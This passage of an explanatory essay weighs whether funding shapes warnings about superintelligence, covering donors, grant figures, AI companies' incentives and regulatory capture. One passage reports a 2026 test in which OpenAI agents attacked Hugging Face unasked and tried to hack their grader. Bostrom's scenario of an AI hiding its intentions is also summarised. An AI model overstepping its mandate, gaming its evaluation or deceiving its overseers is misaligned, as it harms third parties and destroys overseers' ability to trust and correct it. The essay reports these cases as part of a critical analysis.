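# Whether warnings about superintelligence are shaped by money for research

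## What the warnings say and how money could shape them

Superintelligence is AI much more capable than humans across nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built it. Some people who develop AI, and some who only study it, warn that a superintelligence could kill everyone or permanently take control of the future away from people. In the debate over AI, both dangers are called existential risks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first defined the term, more broadly, in *Existential Risks* (2002), as a risk whose bad outcome would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. His definition excludes a world war fought with conventional weapons, because humanity could eventually recover.

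Many people who give these warnings earn their living from work that the warnings make seem important. Critics infer that grants, investment, status or the hope of favourable rules have distorted what they say. Defenders reply that people worried about superintelligence before there was funding for it, or that dismissing the risk pays far more.

### From a 1965 paper to the front pages

The core idea behind the warnings comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that could outdo the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. He called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be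 the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, the documentary film-maker James Barrat points out that people who quote the passage usually drop that condition.

Good's 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century, a forecast quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*. By 1998 he had changed his mind. In a biographical note for an award, which Barrat obtained from Good's former assistant, he suspected that "survival" in his opening sentence should be replaced by "extinction", because competition between nations would keep anyone from stopping the machines. He now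 feared such machines because of the same reasoning about self-improvement that had led him to argue for building them.

Bostrom set out the worry at book length in *Superintelligence* (2014), which he wrote while running the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. He argued that a superintelligent system would pursue whatever goal it had, and that if human welfare was not part of that goal, people could die even though the system had nothing against them. It might also hide its intentions until nobody could stop it. His best-known example is a machine told to make as many paper clips as possible, which turns all available matter, including people, into paper clips and paper-clip factories. Brundage (2015), reviewing the book for the journal *Futures*, found it markedly clearer and more rigorous than earlier work. In *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, the journalist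 Mark O'Connell (2026) recalls spending some months among Bostrom's circle at around that time. He did not believe the small, vocal group, who were worrying about something that was still basically an abstraction.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published in May 2023, is a single sentence saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023) counted more than 350 signatories in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and people from quite different fields, such as the climate scientist Alan Robock. The Center for AI Safety noted in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that Meta's leaders had not signed. The statement gives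 no probability, date or remedy, so people who disagreed about all three could sign it. On the day it was published, the Los Angeles Times (2023) asked whether it was a marketing ploy.

The general public became alarmed in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, left Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. He wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it might wipe out humanity before the decade is over, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." The Khaleej Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reproduces part of his post. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend), publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Both men said that current models pose no such threat, according to the International Business Times'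 *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*.

Within days Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed with him. Isaac and Conger report in *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution* that OpenAI and Anthropic were both planning to sell shares to the public soon. The Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, said he admired Coxon's courage and called predictions of armageddon irresponsible. The science writer Philip Ball complained in Prospect that Coxon and Hubinger had claimed nothing new, and that hardly anyone had asked where their claims came from.

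### Who speaks and who pays them

An interested speaker is someone who gains if others believe them. Most discussion of superintelligence comes from four groups with different interests.

Donors fund charities and safety researchers who try to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophe, through technical or policy work. Some of these donors have ties to effective altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible through giving and careers. AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic get their money from investors and customers. Academics with no stake in either group earn university salaries and compete for research grants. The sceptics have different sources of income. Emily Bender works for the University of Washington and Jack Stilgoe for University College London, Huang's company sells chips to the AI industry, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus publishes his own newsletter.

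Sorting speakers by job title will get some of their incentives wrong, because the categories overlap. The Center for AI Safety lists the signatory David Silver under two employers, Google DeepMind and University College London. Hinton signed as an emeritus professor in the same year that he left Google. Hubinger does safety research for a company.

### Five meanings of "shaped by funding"

Critics who agree that money plays a part in these warnings do not always make the same accusation. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, writes that extinction warnings can also promote the technology as extraordinarily powerful. Even a sincere warning could have that effect. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), argues that when insiders warn of extinction, they mean that their own work is supremely important and demands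 unprecedented investment. Evidence that the warnings help sales would support Serazio's claim but leave most of Seymour's claim about what insiders mean unproven.

In an invented example, a computer scientist named Ruth applies to a foundation for a grant. In her application, she estimates a 10 per cent chance that AI will cause human extinction this century. The foundation awards her the grant, and a critic says that money shaped her estimate. This could mean any of five things.

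Perhaps Ruth privately thinks the chance is 1 per cent and wrote 10 per cent because she expected the foundation to like it. This would be deliberate exaggeration, the only version in which she lies. To show it, the critic needs to find a difference between what she tells the foundation and what she says where her funding isn't at stake, such as in letters to friends, an anonymous survey or a bet.

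Some evidence suggests that staff at the AI companies understate their fears in public rather than exaggerate them. Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers soften their wording for the press and express fear in private. After he resigned, an Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat seen by The New York Times, "It's what we've all been saying." Marcus (2026) thinks the extinction scenario is absurd, but grants in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that Coxon was presumably in a position to report what people at the two companies think. One former employee and a few messages are a small sample, and they are not evidence about what charities write in their applications. Still, a critic who believes that the companies' researchers are simply making up the danger has to explain why those researchers also express fear in private.

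Now suppose that Ruth's private and public numbers match. In 2020 she put the risk at 1 per cent. She then took a job at a safety institute, spent years among colleagues who treated the danger as obvious, and came to believe it was 10 per cent. Nobody asked her to change her mind. The first test can't detect this gradual drift because it only compares her private and public numbers, so the critic needs dated statements from before and after she took the money. He would also have to compare her with a researcher of similar training who read the same papers but took no money of this kind, because AI improved enormously over the same years and Ruth may have raised her estimate for that reason. If the job caused her belief to drift, her estimate should have risen more than the other researcher's.

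Ball suspects something like drift among the industry's leaders. In Prospect he writes that the technology companies cultivated a myth of super-smart men building things beyond ordinary comprehension, so successfully that they now seem to believe it themselves. He could well be right, but because this is a claim about how beliefs changed, only the executives' own earlier statements can confirm it.

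In another version, Ruth has put the risk at 10 per cent since she was a student, and the money has not changed her view. The foundation chose her because she already held it. This is funding selection, and its effect can be strong. Suppose that 10 of 100 researchers put the risk at 10 per cent and the other 90 put it at 1 per cent, so the average is 1.9 per cent. A foundation that worries about extinction gives grants to eight of the worried ten and two of the other ninety. The average among its grant-holders is 8.2 per cent, more than four times the average of the field, although nobody has lied or changed their mind. A reporter who interviews only grant-holders will conclude that experts are alarmed.

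Ruth's record is spotless, so her history cannot show whether the foundation selected her for her beliefs. To find out, the critic has to look at which applicants the foundation turned down and what they believed. Life stories can show only whether a belief came before the money. Coxon came across Bostrom's book at school, years before OpenAI hired him, so his salary did not give him the idea. His story does not show whether the companies hire an unusual number of people who read Bostrom at school.

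The fourth possibility is that money affects which problems Ruth chooses to write about. Say she believes the 10 per cent figure and is also nearly certain that software for screening job applicants treats some of them unfairly. The foundation pays for work on extinction, so she writes about extinction. She means everything she publishes and her beliefs haven't changed, but her readers get a lopsided picture of them. A researcher could detect this by comparing her publications before and after the grant with how she ranks the problems when asked by someone with no money to give. The same test should work for a grant for fairness research, which could keep her just as quiet about extinction.

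Much of the criticism in September 2026 was about emphasis. Stilgoe, whom Ball quotes, fears that rules built "around a future fantasy" would distract governments from existing technology. Marcus thinks that constant talk of the end of the world has made AI's present harms worse. Both complaints could be valid even if the people giving the warnings were honest and unpaid. News editors can also give future risks too much emphasis without receiving any grants.

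Finally, the critic may have cause and effect the wrong way round, because concern can also attract money. Suppose Ruth published her 10 per cent estimate when no foundation was interested in the subject, and a rich reader was so convinced and frightened by her argument that he set up the foundation that now pays her. Dates can distinguish this case from drift, but not from funding selection, because Ruth held her view before she was funded in both. That distinction depends on whether the donor had already decided to pay for research on extinction and merely selected Ruth, or would have spent the money on something else, such as malaria nets, without her warning. Records of his earlier gifts and the reasons he gave at the time would help show which happened.

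These possibilities can also combine. A warning might attract a donor, who then favours people who share the worry. A student who joins the field ten years later finds that nearly everyone paid to work in it agrees with the warning, and her beliefs may drift toward theirs. Proof that the first people to raise the alarm were unpaid would show that they didn't invent it for a living, but not that the field today is a fair sample of informed opinion.

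None of this settles whether 10 per cent is a good estimate, because what caused Ruth's belief is a separate question from whether it is true. She might have made the number up to please the foundation and been right by luck, or reached it honestly and without funding, but through a mistake in her reasoning. Marcus separates the two questions when he accepts Coxon's account of what his colleagues think but rejects their views. A critic who learns that Ruth has an interest has a reason to check her argument more carefully, but he still has to check it. How far he should discount her word is a harder question. Good's forecast of an ultraintelligent machine before 2000 was wrong, whatever his reasons for making it.

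## The case that charities and safety researchers depend on alarm

The day after the Center for AI Safety published its statement in May 2023, Thomas Dietterich told VentureBeat that the prominent people who had signed it baffled him. Dietterich, a machine learning pioneer and emeritus professor of computer science at Oregon State University, said that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute get their money by convincing donors that existential risk from AI is a real and present danger.

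He said that he didn't question the sincerity of the people in these organisations, but that financial incentives are always worth examining, including his own. Researchers like him get grants because they convince government agencies and companies that better AI will advance science, health care, the economy and national defence. On his account, then, both groups depend on a forecast about AI for their funding. He thought his side had the better record, since it had delivered concrete advances while the warnings remained "extremely vague". That may be a reason to trust his side's forecast more, but both groups still have a financial interest in being believed.

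MIRI's requests for money fit his description closely. In a December newsletter, MIRI (2025) announced its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million, including up to $1.6 million from a matching grant. It told donors that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by its founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, was causing wide public discussion, that its staff were spending more and more time with policymakers in Washington, and that its chief executive had just testified to the Canadian House of Commons. A longer version of the appeal described a communications team "working to alert the world to the situation". MIRI's communications strategy for 2024 had already stated the goal of convincing major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI systems worldwide. An organisation with that goal would try to alarm people even if it had all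 the money it needed, so the appeals can't show whether the need for money drives the alarm.

Any charity that fights a danger depends on donors who believe the danger is real. A malaria charity would lose its income if donors stopped believing that malaria kills children, yet nobody infers that the charity made malaria up, and anyone who doubts it can look at hospital records. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a scholarly chapter on the donors and their grantees, explain why nobody can check the danger of extinction from AI in the same way. Extinction would happen only once, so donors have no earlier cases to learn from, and if it never happens they can't tell whether their grants prevented it. They have to rely on indirect signs of progress, and which signs they accept depends on what they already believe about AI.

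MIRI openly warns its donors against counting only results with a short, visible chain of cause and effect. It repeats a colleague's joke that he is on a salary because wages are for people who can demonstrate the value of their work within the hour. A donor who gives on those terms is mostly trusting MIRI's judgement. Dietterich's point is more than a truism about charities because the donor's belief in the danger brings in the money, and neither the donor nor the charity gets feedback that would correct the belief if it were wrong.

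### Who gives, and how much

In the 2000s the field depended on gifts from a few rich people. The *Timeline of AI safety* lists the investor Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as the main early funders. In 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the newly founded Future of Life Institute and helped found OpenAI. According to Campos and Schiff, the new money far exceeded all earlier philanthropic spending on AI safety.

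Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, soon overtook him. The foundation gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It started a programme on AI risk in 2016 and had given $330 million by 2023. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, published in September 2026, it committed $168 million to technical safety research, security and building up the field in 2024, then $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, more than Campos and Schiff count for all the years up to 2023. Some of these commitments cover several years, so recipients will spend the money more slowly than the totals suggest.

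Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) collects figures for the other donors. Manifund is itself one of the smaller funders and calls many of these figures best guesses.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | How it finds grantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | mostly through its own research |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250m | no way to apply for safety grants |
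| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | own research, occasional calls for proposals |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | mostly own research; leaves most proposals unanswered |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | $100m | takes no unsolicited requests |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | applications, which part-time recommenders assess |
| Lightcone Commons | none | $45m | applications, which part-time evaluators assess |
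| Six smaller funders | $32m | $93m | varies |

These add up to roughly $570 million in 2025 and $1.85 billion in 2026, though the totals are uncertain. Some money is counted twice because the funders give to one another. Manifund's figure of $409 million for Coefficient combines the public grants of two funds, and Coefficient's own figure for its technical, security and field-building work that year is lower. The amount expected from Longview, which advises wealthy donors, fell from $350 million in the mid-year edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* to $200 million in the November edition. Not all of the money goes to work on superintelligence. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, also counts biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people as "AI resilience". In June it said it was finalising grants worth more than $130 million, but by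 November it had not published a list of them.

Even allowing for large errors, about half of the total comes from one couple's fortune. Moskovitz is also providing $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round, whereas Tallinn used to finance the rounds alone. In 2025, Coefficient gave about 70 per cent of the sums in the table. An organisation that loses its support can now find other funders more easily than it could then, but none as large.

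Companies and governments pay for safety research too. The UK's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a pool of more than £27 million for alignment research. Its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and charitable donors, none of which publishes its share. Researchers funded by the project therefore get part of their money from the firms whose products they study.

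Defenders answer that all of this is small beside what the AI companies pay. Campos and Schiff describe companies that could offer extremely high wages and so attract the best people, and Coefficient now encourages its grantees to ask for more money to compete on salaries. If a safety researcher at a charity could earn more by building the technology, she isn't warning about it for the pay. This is a good defence of engineers and machine-learning researchers, who can leave MIRI for Google. It is weaker for the people who write MIRI's press releases, or for someone whose whole training came through the safety organisations. It doesn't defend the organisations themselves, because MIRI has no other business to go into.

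The pay gap may also be closing for some jobs. The company that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant rounds advertises engineering posts at $250,000 to $350,000. Those jobs are in grant-making rather than research, but they show that some work in the field now pays well.

### How donors pick people

Dietterich imagined charities persuading donors, but by 2026 the largest donor, Coefficient, was also looking for charities. Coefficient writes that when it thinks an organisation should exist and doesn't, it considers helping to create it part of its job. It thinks that staff at the leading AI companies are especially likely to do more good by starting their own organisations, and in September 2026 it launched Project Tailwind to find such founders, with grants from $200,000 to more than $200 million. Its largest grant for AI safety so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment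 research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. It approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation. He is setting up an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. A typical grant needs approval from one person besides the staff member who investigated it.

Funding can easily select for researchers who take the risk seriously without anyone intending it. Project Tailwind automatically filters out proposals that have nothing to do with catastrophic risks from AI. That is reasonable for a fund with this purpose, but few people who put the risk at one in a million will apply to work on it, so the selection happens before anyone reads an application.

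At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, about 40 people called Speculators each have a budget of $400,000 to $500,000 for quick grants, and an applicant who wins one is guaranteed a place in the next full round. According to Manifund's bulletin, more than 95 per cent of the applications that the fund evaluated in past rounds had received one, so an applicant usually needs a Speculator's support before the full round begins. Part-time recommenders then assess the applications. In 2026 there were 12 recommenders, two of them anonymous. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* classifies the 89 organisations that the fund recommended in 2025 by cause, based on their websites, and finds that 86 per cent of about $34 million went to AI.

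Lightcone Commons, which began in July 2026 with money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and others, publishes the names of its evaluators, who include Yudkowsky, Soares and several well-known writers from the online community that formed around Yudkowsky's essays. Academic fields also let insiders judge grant applications, because they understand the work, but those insiders have usually had to satisfy people outside their own circle first, such as examiners and the editors of general journals. Campos and Schiff note that donors in AI safety had to back people who lacked the usual credentials, because no university taught the subject, and that much of the research appeared on forums without formal peer review. The field also had no older discipline to draw referees from, so an evaluator's own view of the danger counts for more than it would in chemistry.

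None of this shows that donors reward the most frightening forecast. The little direct evidence on how they react to grantees' public statements points, if anything, the other way. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a grant recommendation because it found the recipient's public statements "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". The company behind its grant rounds also says it doesn't want to recommend money for work that would foreseeably inflame and coarsen public debate about AI. A funder with such a rule can punish a grantee for going too far, but also for saying something true and awkward, and people hoping for a grant next year will have noticed this.

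Grantees and funders do disagree, sometimes about nearly everything except the premise that advanced AI could be dangerous. Campos and Schiff describe how people around Open Philanthropy came to think that AI would improve gradually and that the technical problems were tractable. MIRI thought progress might accelerate suddenly and that making the resulting AI safe was extremely difficult. Open Philanthropy supported MIRI anyway. It also gave $30 million to OpenAI, and critics within the field still say this grant hastened the danger it was meant to reduce. Its defenders say OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have bought some influence over how OpenAI handled safety.

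Tallinn is an even odder funder. He put $25 million into Anthropic and led its first large funding round, of $124 million (Salon, 2024). Salon regards this as hypocrisy, since he warns that the race to build such systems could kill everyone. Yet his fund also granted the $1.6 million that matched donations to MIRI in 2025, and MIRI is campaigning to shut down the work that Anthropic does. MIRI would not campaign for that if it were shaping its message to protect his investments.

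In October 2026, Coefficient said that when it invests in AI companies, it will by default give the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial interest in firms its policy grants might affect. The rule doesn't address whether people who want Coefficient's grants come to share its opinions.

The disagreements are real, but they are about how severe the danger is and what to do about it. A researcher who told Coefficient that it was far too pessimistic about alignment might well get a grant, but one who told it that superintelligence was a fantasy and that it should close the programme would be asking it to abandon the fund's purpose. It is hard to measure how strongly the donors select for belief, because they publish many of their grants but very little about the applicants they reject. Coefficient's public database also omits the grant to Resolution.

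### A community that shares its beliefs

Several critics locate the problem in the community that the money sustains. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examine how people who work on AI safety maintain a shared way of deciding what counts as knowledge through online forums and careers advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. Their paper opens with an imagined student who joins a university club, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models and spends evenings on the community's forums, before realising how much the community now influences companies and governments. Nobody in the story bribes the student or asks for a higher estimate of the risk. Each step is sensible for a worried young person, and by the end nearly everyone the student respects agrees about the risk.

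This account of how beliefs could drift is plausible, but it doesn't measure how many people change their minds this way. Ahmed and colleagues also deliberately leave out parallel communities. Physicists and researchers who study bias in AI have mentors, prizes and favourite books too. Without a comparison, a reader can't tell whether the ties in AI safety are unusually tight or just more visible because so much of the discussion happens on public forums. Ahmed's wider work doesn't single out the pessimists. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, the stories that help governments decide which research to fund include AI as a technological revolution and as a geopolitical race, as well as AI as an existential threat.

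Ahmed and colleagues also describe the collapse of the FTX Future Fund, through which Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency billionaire, put a great deal of money into the field in 2022. His exchange went bankrupt that year and the fund dissolved. If the community's beliefs had depended mainly on his money, they should have weakened when it vanished, but Ahmed and colleagues found that the community remained strong. This is only a rough test, because Open Philanthropy was still paying people.

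*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a 2025 position paper from AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that campaigns for accountability in the use of automated systems, makes a more political argument. Müller and Spielkamp say in it that people who put the far future first receive outsized resources because their ideas suit Silicon Valley. They cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy had directed to AI safety research, but give no figure for research on discrimination or labour, so readers can't judge from the comparison whether the resources are outsized. Their best example is Open Philanthropy's fellowship programme, which placed Max Katz in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. This shows that a donor's money can put someone close to power, but they don't establish what advice Katz gave or whether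 Heinrich would have acted differently without him. Müller and Spielkamp take long-term risks seriously, and they concede that empirical research is needed to test one of their central suspicions, that people who put the far future first neglect slow political causes of collapse.

Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, is much harsher. In his view, speculation about superintelligence is "utterly frivolous but not harmless", and tech entrepreneurs funded existential risk studies because the ideas flattered their outlook. Citing earlier studies, he describes the field's scholars as mostly white men from rich Western countries at well-endowed institutions. His paper is an overview of other people's criticism and has no data of its own. He writes that the field serves questionable interests in the AI industry "intentionally or coincidentally", which leaves open the important question of whether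 it does so on purpose. He also discusses Bankman-Fried's fraud and a racist email that Bostrom wrote in 1996, which are discreditable but don't explain why other people believe that AI is dangerous.

Grba relies on critics including the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres. In joint work, they trace both the ambition to build human-level AI and the fear of it back to twentieth-century eugenics, by way of transhumanism, the movement to enhance human beings through technology. Their evidence is historical texts and the connections between the people who wrote them. This history of ideas could explain why certain billionaires found the ideas congenial and funded them, but it can't show that a researcher raised her estimate of the danger after getting a grant.

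David Karpf, who studies politics and the internet, thinks the accusation of dishonesty is mistaken. *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (Karpf, 2026), published in September 2026, days after Coxon left Anthropic, argues that the people giving these warnings "do believe what they are saying". Karpf thinks nearly all of them belong to the Rationalists, the community around Yudkowsky's essays and the website LessWrong, and have talked one another into the same extreme conclusions. He compares the movement's place in Silicon Valley to Scientology's in Hollywood. He grants that Coxon gave up a very well-paid job, but expected him to have another one in AI safety within a week. If such jobs are that easy to find, resigning is less of a sacrifice than it looks.

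Karpf overstates how uniform the community is. He writes that Rationalists don't want governments to regulate the industry, but MIRI, the organisation most closely tied to Yudkowsky, has drafted an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence and lobbies politicians to adopt something like it. Campos and Schiff report a long-running quarrel within the field over whether OpenAI and Anthropic do more harm than good. They also report that Lightcone Infrastructure closed one of its core programmes because it feared the programme was speeding AI up, which it would not have done if it only wanted to keep the grants coming.

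His main point still holds. If 50 people learned to fear superintelligence from the same essays and then discussed it mostly with one another, they aren't 50 independent witnesses. A journalist who counts them as 50 makes the same mistake as one who interviews only a foundation's grant-holders. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* makes a milder version of this complaint, arguing that by building their own intellectual world outside universities, these researchers escaped academia's problems but perhaps lost some of its strengths. Hinton and Bengio are harder to dismiss on these grounds, because they made their careers in mainstream machine learning long before they began giving these warnings.

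In mainstream machine learning, social pressure could discourage warnings. Sara Hooker, who then led the research nonprofit Cohere for AI, told VentureBeat that existential risk had been a "fringe topic" at a large machine-learning conference in May 2023, and that the few researchers who raised it felt marginalised. She disagreed with them and wanted more attention for present risks. Speaking up at that conference carried a small social penalty, even if it might have brought benefits elsewhere.

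### Donors who believed it already

By July 2026, AI's new fame had not yet brought in much money from recent converts. AI had been widely covered in the news since 2023, and hundreds of experts had signed a warning about extinction. If charities depended on persuading donors, they should have recruited many new ones in those years. But the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* reviewed the field that July and found that almost all the big funders, except the OpenAI Foundation, had been giving to it for a long time. The growth came largely from people who were already convinced and decided to give more.

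This weakens the simplest form of Dietterich's argument, at least for recent years, because the main donors didn't need a new scare to start giving. But a subtler incentive remains. An organisation whose income depends on a few believers has to avoid disappointing them, and a grantee who concluded that the danger had passed would find it uncomfortable to tell them.

Coefficient says it is speeding up partly because many experts now expect AI to transform society sooner than they used to. Its head of grant-making on AI safety now expects this too, mostly because of rapid progress in the systems, AI that writes software by itself, the companies' revenue and her own daily use of the products. Coefficient also expects other philanthropists to bring a lot of money, and wants organisations large enough to spend it well. The revenue and the software would exist without safety charities, which is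 a problem for the view, expressed in the podcast *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, that the community is "propped up by its own spiral of reproduced urgency".

Yet Coefficient also pays for some of the evidence that could change its mind. It has renewed its support for Epoch AI, which measures how fast AI is advancing, with $68 million over three years, and has recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how AI systems might deceive their developers. Both do technical work that outsiders can check, and a funder worried about AI has every reason to pay for good measurements. But when Coefficient reports in a post that experts have become more worried, some of those experts may be people it supports, and it doesn't say how many.

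## The case that AI companies gain from warning about their own products

Dietterich's argument about charities doesn't carry over to companies. A safety charity would lose its purpose if it stopped believing in the danger, but Anthropic would still have Claude to sell. It took in $33.2 billion from subscribers and customers who pay by use in the first nine months of 2026, about 13 times as much as a year earlier, according to News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). A critic therefore has to explain how a business gains by telling the public that its product might kill everyone.

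Critics offer two explanations of how AI companies gain from these warnings. The warnings may serve as advertising, because investors and customers who hear that AI could end the world conclude that it must also be good at ordinary office work. Or they may frighten governments into writing rules that only large firms can meet. Critics often make both accusations in the same article, but a company that wanted good advertising would behave differently from one that wanted protective rules.

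### Danger as advertising

The law professor Ryan Calo wrote in Undark in 2023, after the Center for AI Safety published its statement, that "doomsaying is great marketing." He knew many of the signatories and thought most of them were sincerely worried. But he argued that a manager who hears that AI could end humanity takes this as a sign of how powerful the technology is, and expects her competitors to adopt it before she does. Governments likewise expect China to adopt it first, so they become reluctant to hold back their own companies.

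In September 2026 the economist Dean Baker wrote in The National Memo's *The Big Whine* that talk of destroying humanity could excite "increasingly skeptical investors" just before Anthropic and OpenAI's planned share sales. The former congressman Adam Kinzinger similarly said that when Sam Altman predicted AI would eliminate huge amounts of human work, he was in effect telling every investor that they must not miss the boom.

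Kinzinger's example is more convincing than Baker's. A machine that can do an accountant's job is worth up to an accountant's salary, so a warning about lost jobs is also a sales forecast. The same is true of warnings about hacking, because a model that can break into a bank's computers can also find the security holes for the bank, which may gladly pay for that. But a machine that escapes its owner's control is defective, and nobody wants to buy it.

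During a test in July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being asked to. They also tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei (2026) gives this incident as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. A customer who reads about it learns that the agents are very capable and that they may do something other than what he is paying for. The warning works as an advertisement only if the capability impresses him more than the risk puts him off. That may well happen with some customers, but critics haven't shown that it does.

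Amodei himself describes a more ordinary commercial benefit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic recruited joined because of some responsible practice it was known for, and that he sometimes sees a similar effect on customers. His point is that good behaviour spreads, because he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. But it also means that a reputation for caution helps Anthropic hire, and that reputation is worth more when people think the danger is serious. Quartz read an earlier essay of his on AI's risks as partly "a positioning statement". Anthropic can benefit in this way without anyone being impressed by the apocalypse, as long as people think somebody careful should be in charge of the technology.

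The second essay, published on 30 November 2026, also affected share prices. In it, Amodei mentioned that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own for security reasons, and that Claude had sped this up. Shares in the software companies Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell during the day, as Mynavi News reports in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Anthropic's own shares rose 5 per cent, according to the Bulgarian report *Страх от загуба на контрол*, which cites CNBC. The essay evidently impressed some investors with Anthropic's product, but through the remark about replacing software rather than the warning. A single day's trading is also weak evidence, especially after Anthropic's volatile first week on the market.

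### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle gave the capture argument its best-known form in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Some American towns banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the ban because they thought Sunday drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained from the ban because it closed their legal competitors for the day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the law, so the bootleggers didn't have to argue for it in public.

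The Baptists and bootleggers don't need to conspire, or even to like each other. In the model, the Baptists must be sincere, since nobody would listen to them otherwise, so proof that Hinton and Bengio mean every word would not refute it. To find out whether bootleggers are involved, one has to look at the details of the rule and ask who would profit.

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, applied the "bootleggers and Baptists" model to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). His Baptists are people who truly believe that AI threatens humanity. His bootleggers are executives who would make more money if the government approved a few AI vendors and sheltered them from start-ups and from open-source software, which anyone can copy and use. He added that people who receive salaries or grants to spread alarm are probably bootleggers too, which would include the charities. Andreessen also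 has a financial interest, because his firm invests in the start-ups that such rules would hurt.

He later claimed that officials in the Biden administration had told him AI would be "a game of two or three big companies working closely with the government", as PJ Media's *The AI 'Pause' Might Not Be What You Think it Is* (2026) reports. This is his own recollection, and partly a paraphrase. Even if it is accurate, it shows only that officials wanted a small, controllable industry, not that the companies had asked for one.

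In May 2023 Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that Congress should set up an agency that could grant and revoke licences to develop AI above a certain level of capability. He also asked for safety standards and independent audits. A licence is the kind of rule closest to what Andreessen feared, because nobody can enter the market without one. Altman urged the senators to spare smaller companies and open-source projects, and a high enough threshold would have done so, but it would still have protected the firms above it from those about to reach it. Calo found it telling that Altman also warned he might pull OpenAI out of Europe if European rules became too burdensome. That behaviour is consistent with being a bootlegger, but also with simply thinking that some rules are good and others bad.

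In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing a sophisticated strategy of regulatory capture based on fear-mongering. He blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he said was damaging start-ups. Amodei replied that the Californian law Anthropic had supported exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million. If so, that law can't be burdening new start-ups. Sacks would have a better case if he argued that it burdens companies just as they become large enough to compete with Anthropic.

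In September 2026 Donald Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. The article responds by citing the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries as a rule acquire their own regulation. PJ Media gives the example of nineteenth-century railroads, which used federal rules to guarantee their profits. Both answers are compatible with Trump's remark, since industries often ask for regulation, but of a kind that won't bankrupt them.

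### What the rules would cost

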